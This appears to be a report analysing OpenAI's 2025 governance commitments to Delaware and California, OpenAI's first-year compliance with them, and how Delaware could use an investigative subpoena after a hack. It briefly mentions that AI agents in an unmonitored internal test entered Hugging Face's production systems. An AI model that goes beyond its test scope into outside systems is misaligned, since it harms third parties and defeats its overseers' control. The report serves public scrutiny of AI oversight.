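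The committee's right of oversight clearly applies, because testing is part of model development, and isolation and monitoring are safety practices. The committee could ask to see the test plan. Its approval right probably also allows it to insist on monitoring, although that depends on the unpublished contract.

The mission-only rule binds only OpenAI PBC's directors. They would breach it if the board refused to pay for monitoring because it would delay a profitable product, but an engineer who left out the monitoring to save time would not. To show a breach, Delaware would have to trace the failure to something the directors decided or knowingly tolerated, such as a testing program that routinely ran without monitors.

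Not For Private Gain reads the commitments more broadly, arguing that they concern "precisely these types of decisions", including how to test an unreleased model and whether to supervise it. This argument is convincing for the committee's oversight, but less convincing for the mission-only rule unless there is evidence that the directors were involved.

The power to halt a release may not help if the model is a research prototype that OpenAI never intends to sell, because there is no release to stop. The committee could use its wider power to require "mitigation measures" and order staff to end the test. OpenAI could reply that the clause is about releases, since it ends by referring to thresholds that would permit one. The committee would have a stronger case if it relied on its oversight of development and its approval right. If OpenAI is testing a model that it also sells, as it was with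 GPT-5.6 Sol, an order about the public release would not necessarily stop the copies running inside the company.

Kolter's right to information also has a gap, because it covers only the safety information the company gives to OpenAI PBC's directors. If a warning doesn't get past on-call staff, as may have happened with the alert of 27 June 2026, the directors don't receive it, and this commitment doesn't entitle Kolter to it either. The Foundation can use its right of access to request records and speak to employees, but it would first need a reason to ask.

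None of the eight commitments requires OpenAI to tell Jennings about a safety incident. The advance notice she receives is about corporate governance, such as a change in who controls the company. She may still learn of incidents at the regular meetings with OpenAI that the full Statement provides for.

### Delaware's Statement and California's memorandum

Delaware's full Statement of No Objection adds requirements to the eight commitments in the announcement. Not For Private Gain's comparison with California's document covers 19 numbered paragraphs of the statement. The additional terms require OpenAI PBC to have a majority of independent directors and to report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI must also keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, and directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties.

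California obtained nearly the same terms in a different form. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement between Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit, signed by a senior lawyer in Bonta's office and OpenAI's deputy general counsel. Delaware's document is a statement that Jennings issued after securing commitments as a condition of the restructuring. A signed agreement makes it easier to show that OpenAI accepted each term, which could matter if the company disputed one.

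Only a few of the terms are specific to California. OpenAI must keep the headquarters of both the Foundation and OpenAI PBC in the state and notify Bonta before moving either one out. The memorandum records that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta presented OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state as one of his main achievements.

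Both states get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. Both can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. California's memorandum lets Bonta treat a notice as never filed if OpenAI leaves out required information. It also entitles him to advance notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority.

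California's memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. But the promise that the Foundation will control OpenAI PBC lasts only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which its board can choose to give up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do that. The attorneys general would still have three weeks' warning of a transaction that changed control of the company.

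California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose authority OpenAI accepted in advance. Bonta's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. Obsolete reported that both attorneys general made their decisions conditional on OpenAI meeting its commitments and reserved the right to go to court. Jennings said at the time that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". Not For Private Gain's comparison leaves out the standard contractual clauses, so it doesn't show whether Delaware's Statement also names a court or limits how the Statement can end.

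### Objections and replies

Some critics thought the conditions were weak, while others thought the attorneys general should have stopped the restructuring. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain had argued in *An Open Letter* that ending the nonprofit's control would violate its directors' duty to the public. By November, it called the final terms "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but still considered them contrary to the charitable mission. The nonprofit had controlled every decision under the old structure. Under the new one, the mission had priority only on safety and security, which did not explicitly include lobbying, for example.

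The largest dispute was about money. Removing the profit caps let investors keep gains that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps over $500 billion. His estimate depends on OpenAI becoming extraordinarily profitable, because the caps would have made little difference otherwise. But the nonprofit was designed to benefit in that case, and its 26% holding is a poor substitute for the gains above the caps. Before the final terms came out, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had asked both attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

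Altman replied that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not when there were many competitors. He wanted "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". According to Obsolete, OpenAI also told Bonta in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales doubted this, since the caps still allowed investors up to 100 times their money. Even if OpenAI needed to offer new investors better terms, that doesn't explain why it should also lift the caps for earlier investors, who had accepted them.

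Other critics expected the Foundation to have no real control over the business. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The two organizations' boards are nearly identical, which supports his view. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, saw the overlap as less serious because people who serve on both boards still owe a duty to the mission that an attorney general can enforce. Markov is right about the law, but an attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong, whereas an independent board might prevent it.

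The Foundation's finances could also influence its judgment. Its warrant pays out only if OpenAI's value grows enormously, so its directors have a reason to favor rapid growth. Not For Private Gain warned that this might affect the committee's decisions on releasing models. Pressure from the stock market may add to the problem if OpenAI goes public, which Altman told reporters was "the most likely path" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

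Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". The review had lasted more than a year, so "hastily arranged" is a poor description, though California signed only two weeks after OpenAI's final notice. His legal objection is stronger. Lovely reported that experts he had spoken to thought OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. Lovely suspected that the attorneys general, both elected officials, had made a political choice.

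In its May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) denied the accusation that it was breaking the law, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". When the deal closed, Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, said that the nonprofit was still in control and now had "a direct path to major resources".

Jennings defended the result as the product of "a long and intensive negotiation". She said OpenAI could remain a global innovator under a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". The first plan had no such requirement, so its addition addresses the fears of that plan's critics. Her defense doesn't explain why she accepted 26% as fair compensation for the lost profit caps, and her announcement gives no figures from Moelis's analysis.

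## OpenAI's record under those conditions in the first year

No public evidence proves that OpenAI broke any of the 2025 commitments in their first year, but outsiders can't check several of the most important ones. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, assessed 20 terms from Delaware's Statement and California's memorandum. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, where it saw no sign of a breach but had no confirmation. It judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three: the mission-only rule, the resources OpenAI PBC gives the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. It rated the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

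Around the anniversary, the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, judged OpenAI more harshly. The site appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations. It refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and the coalition wrote to him on 6 May, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition's members include Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity and Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, whose *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) called on the federal securities regulator to step in as well. The website grades OpenAI against California's memorandum, but Delaware's terms are similar enough that most of its criticisms apply there too.

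For the eight commitments that Delaware announced, the public record supports these answers:

| Commitment | Formal compliance | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | No sign of a breach | Whether this power would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027 or sooner |
| Same mission, and use of the Charter | Both remain in place | How OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a safer project |
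| Mission-only rule | The rule is in the company's certificate | Whether directors followed it |
| Powers of the Safety and Security Committee | The committee remains part of the Foundation and has delayed models | Its staff, its budget and its part in the July test |
| Zico Kolter's separate seat and right to information | Kolter is not on the company's board | Whether he heard of the warnings before the hack |
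| Foundation's access to the company's staff and technology | Presumably covered by a contract | What the company has provided |
| Two directors on the Foundation's board only | Met on 9 September 2026 | How much influence they have |
| Advance notice of governance changes | No known failure | What notices Delaware has received |

### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as its second separate director on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the 28 October deadline. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and became an adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models.

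The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a "non-voting observer" on the company's board, so he counts toward the two required directors. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both the company and nonprofit boards, which would have left OpenAI one director short. His observer role also goes beyond what Delaware required, since the commitments guaranteed such access only to the committee's chair.

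California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, according to the California Department of Justice. Christiano was not a director in October 2025, but that is a weak basis for arguing that an existing director had to leave the company's board. "Current" could equally mean current at the deadline, and Delaware's announcement doesn't use the word.

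The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum", made at the last minute and perhaps for publicity after the hack. Seven weeks is hardly the last minute, but OpenAI had passed up an earlier chance. On 21 July, the day it admitted responsibility for the hack, it put two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, on both boards, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. Keeping either of them off the company's board would have met the commitment then.

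OpenAI answers the suspicion about publicity by saying that Christiano's appointment builds on its commitments to the two states, and that the Foundation benefits from "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He fits that description. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that he has warned of a real risk that humans will irreversibly lose control of AI, and that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to make that risk acceptable.

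He also has a potential conflict of his own because, according to OpenAI's announcement, he still holds his government post. OpenAI says he will recuse himself as a government adviser from all matters involving the company and from all model evaluations. The recusal does not restrict his work for the Foundation.

Christiano's arrival changed the Foundation's full board only slightly. The Foundation had eight directors before July, one of whom was not on the company's board. It now has eleven, including two who are not on the company's board. The other nine still have enough votes to decide who sits on that board, including whether they keep their own seats. Christiano could have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee, which he also joined. If the four members it had in November 2025 are all still serving, two of its five members now owe no duty to OpenAI PBC.

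### The independence of the other directors

Both states required a majority of OpenAI PBC's directors to be independent. California's wording excludes employees and anyone with a relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment", but the company's own board decides which relationships and interests count.

Altman is the only employee among the nine directors who serve on both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, however, six of the nine, including Altman, have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

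- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products.

If every such tie disqualified a director, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would count as independent, well short of a majority. OpenAI has treated some directors with outside ties as independent, which the wording allows. To prove a breach, a state would probably have to show that the board's decision was unreasonable or that it never made one. Not For Private Gain could not confirm that OpenAI had set up the three committees of independent directors that both states also required.

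Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI revealed more of these interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites court documents on a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. It reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. D'Angelo's stake is the most relevant to safety because he sits on the Safety and Security Committee, and a chip supplier gains when OpenAI trains more models. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

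KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The trial concerned his complaint that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors are independent under the 2025 terms.

### The Safety and Security Committee's known activity

Kolter's testimony at the trial in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he had met no resistance from the company.

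Not For Private Gain counts this as compliance with the commitment on halting releases. That may be slightly generous. Kolter has led the committee since 2024 and the quoted testimony gives no dates, so one or both of the formal delays could have come before the restructuring. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

Nothing public shows how often the committee meets, what it spends or whether anybody works for it full time. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) said the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so it could easily have afforded a few specialist staff for the committee.

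The memorandum obliges OpenAI PBC to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this term when it says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. If the company and the Foundation disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the reason may be that the Foundation's directors didn't ask for them, not that the company refused. The question for Delaware would then be whether those directors had neglected their duties.

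Taylor's testimony suggests why they might not have asked. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the committee's role. Still, the description is odd coming from the chair of a board that Delaware made responsible for overseeing safety. The announcement of Christiano's appointment is closer to the 2025 terms, because it says the committee governs safety practices "across all of OpenAI".

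OpenAI can reply that the committee draws on the company's large safety staff. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Kolter's estimate that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. These employees can give the committee technical knowledge that five part-time directors could not gather alone. But they work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, so they are a poor substitute for advisers who report to the committee.

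It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed the July test before it began. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed. If the committee saw the plan for a test without automatic monitoring and let it go ahead, its members would have to explain that decision. If it never saw the plan, Delaware could ask whether OpenAI had bypassed the approval right or whether the committee had chosen not to review such tests. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the committee reviewed the contract OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026.

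### Safety policies and the mission-only rule

The clearest evidence that OpenAI put safety before revenue is its decision in August to slow training and hold back Astra, after finding that the model might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) nevertheless found it hard to tell whether the new security measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet fully explained the hack. The company was also under heavy public pressure by then, so the pause is weak evidence of how its directors weighed safety against revenue before July.

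Not For Private Gain criticizes how OpenAI handled its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September it hadn't updated the text for 17 months, and the text still didn't mention the company's new structure. OpenAI had also intended to add safeguards for "critical" models before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the safeguards were added. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to update the framework, then restarted its largest training run ten days later. Not For Private Gain accepts that the company was taking new precautions with Astra but objects that it was improvising them.

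In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. A company that breaks the policy it adopted under the California law faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers models it releases. OpenAI therefore faces less legal risk under that law from a careless internal test than from a careless release, even though the hack began with an internal test. This makes Delaware's commitment more important, because the committee's authority extends to development.

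The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the California law. In February, it claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not. OpenAI wrote the rule and chose the reading that allowed the release. The committee could have insisted on the stricter reading, and its records would show whether it discussed the point.

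The second accusation came after the release of Astra, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Even if true, neither accusation would automatically mean that OpenAI had breached Delaware's terms, but each would give an investigator a specific decision to examine for commercial motives.

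Delaware's full Statement also requires OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "partially compliant" with this term because Florida's attorney general has sued the company over the adequacy of its protections, and child safety experts also have doubts about them.

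### Disbanded teams and departing staff

The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring. Its longer explanation contradicts this by spreading the four closures over about two years. OpenAI closed the first two, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of their research.

OpenAI did close the third, its mission alignment team, in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the seven employees elsewhere and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". The team promoted OpenAI's mission and did not test models for danger, so its closure is weak evidence of reduced safety work. But the closure looks bad for a company that had recently promised Delaware to put that mission first.

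The fourth case is disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report. In Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologized for its original story and wrote that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness.

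Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also added OpenAI's denial but pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether that is still a team. Constantin worried that nobody would see all the risks together, and OpenAI says that Jain does. The *OpenAI Report Card* is wrong to place the change "right before" the hack, because the Financial Times dated it about two weeks afterwards.

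Several senior people have left. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety, was leaving by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's work on ethics, left in the same period. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to the trade outlet Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

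None of the 2025 commitments sets a minimum number of safety staff or protects a particular team. Reorganizations and resignations would matter legally only if they left the committee unable to do its work, or if directors cut safety work to save money. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's because he knew how OpenAI prepared its public statements on safety. He would also be a useful witness for Delaware.

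### The word "safely" in the mission statement

Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year and found that the company had removed the word "safely" from the description of its mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as proof that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission during the restructuring.

The commitment, however, concerns the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. That mission has to stay the same and match the company's. Not For Private Gain found no change to it since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant. A shorter summary in a tax filing does not amend the certificate. OpenAI also still writes on its website that the mission requires advancing AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact".

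Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit governance at Tufts University, told Fortune that this language did little to reassure him. He expects it to be hard to hold either organization's board accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions it. Delaware's mission-only rule partly addresses this concern because it explicitly covers safety and security issues. But because the mission is to make AI benefit everyone, directors could still argue that faster progress is the greater benefit. In 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology, which would help the department counter that argument.

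### Public reports and outside assessors

OpenAI PBC had not published its first annual report on the mission by early September 2026. If the year runs from the restructuring, the report was due around the end of October. It is unclear whether the company has published it since. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose the committee's staff and budget, the incidents it heard about and the decisions it made. OpenAI could meet its commitment with a report that leaves out all of this.

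In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Two days after announcing the pilot, OpenAI said that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. That goes further than its August rule, which covered reinforcement learning and tests.

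These measures are OpenAI PBC's own, and they don't show that the Foundation is supervising the company. Jennings can check that more directly because the 2025 terms require members of the Foundation's board to be available to meet her office twice a year, and senior company executives at least every quarter, as Not For Private Gain explained. Her office could have asked about the July test at these meetings before it issued a subpoena, but neither side has disclosed whether the meetings took place or what they discussed.

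## How a Delaware investigative subpoena works

The 2025 terms already entitle Jennings to regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and executives, but a subpoena gives her more leverage because she can ask a judge to order the company to hand over any subpoenaed records it withholds. No source names the statute behind the OpenAI subpoena. The two main possibilities under Delaware law differ most in whether a judge has to approve the subpoena before the state sends it.

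### The general power and the consumer-fraud power

The broader power is in the *State Department of Justice* chapter of Title 29 of the Delaware Code. Section 2504(4) lets the attorney general issue subpoenas for testimony and evidence when she investigates "matters involving the public peace, safety and justice". Under section 2508(a), she or any of her assistants can also put people under oath and compel them to attend. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *In Re Hawkins* in 1956 that the power extends to documents. It reasoned that lawmakers meant to give the attorney general powers like those of a grand jury, the panel of citizens that investigates suspected crimes.

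The Delaware DOJ issues this kind of subpoena itself, without asking a court. KDM Development petitioned the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to quash, or cancel, one of these subpoenas. Glasscock (2023), in *KDM Development Corp. v. The Consumer Protection Unit*, dismissed the petition because KDM had relied on rules for court-authorized subpoenas. KDM then went to the Superior Court, the state's main trial court, and lost there too.

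The narrower power is in Title 6, in the Delaware Code's *Consumer Fraud* subchapter. The attorney general must have reason to believe that somebody has broken the trade practices law or is about to. She needs a judge's order before she can serve an "investigative demand". The demand must describe the suspected conduct and cite the law against it. The recipient may have to write a report under oath and answer questions as well as produce records, but the report and the questions can cover only the sale, lease or advertisement of goods and services. That limit makes the power better suited to an inquiry into how OpenAI markets ChatGPT than to one into an internal test.

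Baker called the order to OpenAI an "investigative subpoena", which fits the general power better, though a journalist's choice of words is weak evidence. Even if the office used Title 29, we couldn't tell from that what kind of case it is considering. Its Consumer Protection Unit used Title 29 in January 2026 to subpoena a roofing contractor, Mastercraft, over suspected consumer fraud, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Motion to Enforce Subpoena Duces Tecum and for State's Fees* (2026).

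### Drafting and service

The office drafts a list of requests, chooses the period they cover and sets a date for the response. In February 2023, for example, it subpoenaed the outdoor retailer Cabela's about ammunition that shoplifters had taken from a Delaware store. The subpoena cited one firearms law "and/or other laws". When Cabela's asked what the other laws were, the office withdrew the subpoena and issued a new one in March that listed them, as Superior Court Judge Jurden recounts in *State of Delaware, ex rel. Kathleen Jennings v. Cabela's Inc* (2024).

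In the new version, the office asked for 22 categories of documents going back to January 2018, a date it chose to match the five-year time limit for prosecuting one of the suspected offenses. The office also attached an investigator's sworn account of an interview with a shoplifter, who said the ammunition was easy to steal.

In a 1959 case, Delaware Chief Justice Southerland found it understandable that the attorney general had named neither the suspected crime nor the suspect, because publicity could harm a person whom the state never went on to charge. A court that needed to know more could still order the attorney general to disclose it. So OpenAI may not know exactly what Delaware suspects, even after receiving the subpoena.

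Serving the subpoena should have been simple, because every Delaware corporation must have a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers. The consumer-fraud statute also allows service in person or by registered mail, inside or outside Delaware.

### Negotiation, documents and testimony

The office often extends its first deadline. It gave Cabela's two weeks to respond to the March subpoena, then extended that to three months. In April the two sides signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company then produced a one-page job description and a heavily redacted page of data on losses. In June it sent 53 pages of objections.

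Mastercraft gave even less, missing its original deadline of 9 February and a second one in March. In April its lawyer called the request an "insurmountable task", and ten days later he told the state that his client had given him no documents. The Delaware Department of Justice went to court in May.

OpenAI has far more material to search than either company. The outside investigators alone worked from about 1.2 million message board entries, so Delaware and OpenAI would probably have to agree on search terms or samples. Large companies usually deliver records in batches, starting with the easiest to find. Delaware could ask for the incident reports from 27 June first and leave the agents' logs for later.

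The office can also question witnesses before it has all the documents. It took sworn testimony from one of Mastercraft's principals in March 2026, while the company was still withholding its records. At OpenAI, the obvious witnesses are the on-call staff who decided the test didn't need to stop. If they live in California, Delaware may need a California court's help to make them testify, because a state's power over individual witnesses generally ends at its border.

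A witness can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but a company has no such right. Taylor (1973), in *In Re Blue Hen Country Network, Inc*, also held that an executive can't withhold corporate records on the ground that he wrote or keeps them. OpenAI would have to hand over an incriminating internal message even if its author had refused to testify.

### Objections that OpenAI could raise

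The Blue Hen case also supplies the test that Delaware judges still use. The attorney general was investigating whether a company had misled people who bought its shares. The company argued that the state needed probable cause, as it would for a search warrant. Judge Taylor disagreed and held that a subpoena for documents only has to be reasonable, which means that it must:

- describe the records with reasonable particularity;
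- ask only for records that are relevant to the investigation;
- cover a reasonable period.

The company had to produce its stock records. But the judge found it unclear why the state needed all the company's account books and all its board minutes, and told the attorney general to justify those two requests.

To meet this test, according to Jurden, the state must show that it is more likely than not investigating a matter of public peace, safety and justice, and that its requests are a reasonable part of that investigation. It doesn't have to show that anybody broke the law or defend its request for each document separately. Once it has justified a category of documents, the recipient must show that the request is clearly unreasonable.

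Cabela's objected that the state's request covered records from every store within 100 miles, including about four outside Delaware. Jurden allowed it, partly because the state wanted to check whether the stores were following company policy. OpenAI would therefore struggle to withhold relevant records just because it keeps them in San Francisco.

An objection about burden has to be specific. In the KDM case, the Superior Court decided that the "time and effort" of answering was not in itself an undue burden. OpenAI would need to explain which searches are excessive and why, and Delaware could respond by narrowing them.

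Privilege will probably matter more. A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but it normally has to list what it withholds so that the state can challenge the claim. OpenAI said in August that it was reviewing the hack with outside advisers. If those advisers include lawyers, OpenAI could claim privilege over their interview notes and advice. The messages staff sent one another in June would not become privileged just because a lawyer collected them later.

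OpenAI also has trade secrets, such as how it trained the research model. Cabela's objected on trade-secret grounds without identifying its secrets, and Jurden replied that the court could issue an order protecting them later. A judge would be more likely to limit who can read OpenAI's technical records than to excuse the company from producing them.

*Delaware v. Salasky*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a 2013 ruling that gave the attorney general "virtually unfettered discretion" over matters of public safety. But courts occasionally side with recipients. In *In Re McGowen* (1973), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge should have quashed a subpoena that sent evidence to police officers for a routine investigation. In 1989 the Superior Court quashed one that prosecutors had issued five weeks into a trial. In both cases the state had used the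 power for the wrong purpose. That would be hard to argue about an inquiry that began soon after a well-documented hack.

### Going to court

A recipient that ignores a general subpoena is not automatically fined. The Delaware DOJ has to file a motion to enforce it in the Superior Court, and the recipient can respond with a motion to quash. Other state agencies also depend on the courts for enforcement. When AT&T refused to give Delaware's Department of Finance some records for an audit, the department had to sue (Seitz, 2021).

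The Cabela's dispute shows how slow enforcement can be. The state filed its motion in June 2023. A month later the company moved the case to federal court, arguing that one of the firearms laws was unconstitutional. The federal judge sent it back in January 2024 and made Cabela's pay the state's legal fees, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Federal judge sides with Jennings against Cabela's* (2024). Jurden ordered the company to comply that August, 17 months after the March subpoena. Jennings summed up the company's conduct as "delay, delay, delay", WHYY reported. Owen Lefkon, one of the state's lawyers in the case, later led its talks with OpenAI, so his office has recent experience with such disputes. If OpenAI resisted for as long, Delaware might not get the records until 2028.

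A company that disobeys the court's order risks being held in contempt. In Mastercraft's case, the state also asked for its legal fees, accusing the contractor of responding in bad faith to two successive subpoenas. The consumer-fraud statute also lets a court suspend or annul the charter of a Delaware corporation that ignores a demand. A judge seems very unlikely to do that to OpenAI over a late document, but the threat would strengthen the state's position in negotiations.

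Since April 2026, some recipients of state subpoenas have also been able to challenge them in federal court. The US Supreme Court ruled that a religious nonprofit could bring such a challenge against New Jersey's demand for information about its donors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the decision was unanimous and that the nonprofit did not have to wait for a state court to order it to comply. The OpenAI Foundation is also a nonprofit, but the ruling would help it only if Delaware asked for something that burdened free speech or association, such as a donor list. A demand for records of a cybersecurity test would be unlikely to do so.

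### Confidentiality and sharing with other states

Sections 2504 and 2508 contain no secrecy rule, so OpenAI could publish the subpoena unless it has agreed not to or a court has forbidden it. The office has to send county court clerks a list of the people it has subpoenaed, but the list documents witness costs and doesn't include the requests.

The state would probably refuse a journalist's request for the subpoena. Delaware's public records law exempts investigatory files, even after an investigation closes, according to an official opinion on Ezel, *Can a Delaware county refuse to release fire department radio recordings* (2024). Another exemption covers records about pending or potential lawsuits. An agency that relies on it must justify its refusal, sometimes in a sworn statement, according to a second opinion on Ezel.

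People suing OpenAI might have a better chance of getting the state's investigatory files by subpoena. In a 2020 lawsuit over a poultry processor's wastewater, a Delaware judge refused to let environmental regulators use the exemption for such files to avoid subpoenas, the Associated Press (2020) reported. OpenAI would therefore want a written confidentiality agreement before it handed over anything sensitive. The Delaware DOJ may be wary of signing one, since it received only two pages under its agreement with Cabela's.

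The two sections neither forbid nor expressly allow Delaware to share documents with other states. Jennings could probably pass records to Bonta, her partner in the 2025 negotiations, unless an agreement or a court order prevents it. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer who advises companies on state investigations, expects Alabama to share what it receives, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). States also investigate as a group from the start. New York served the June subpoena on behalf of 42 attorneys general, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reported.

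The investigation could end without the public hearing anything more. Neither section requires the attorney general to announce a result or confirm that she has closed an inquiry. She might find no violation, leave the matter to a state that has already sued, or accept changes that OpenAI makes privately. Most of what the public knows about the Cabela's and Mastercraft subpoenas comes from court files that exist because those companies resisted, and there may be no such file if OpenAI cooperates.

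### What Alabama asked OpenAI

Alabama's published subpoena shows in detail what a state may want to know about the hack, though it was written under Alabama law and Delaware's requests may differ. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is dated 20 August, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office mailed it to OpenAI's general counsel the same day. Attorney General Steve Marshall announced it on 24 August, and OpenAI had until 14 September to respond. The order carries the name of Katherine Robertson, then his chief counsel, who will take over the investigation when she succeeds him.

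Alabama made sixteen requests under its deceptive trade practices law, but none mentions advertising or what OpenAI told its customers. In its announcement, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which is a complaint about careless testing. OpenAI could argue that the requests have little to do with the law.

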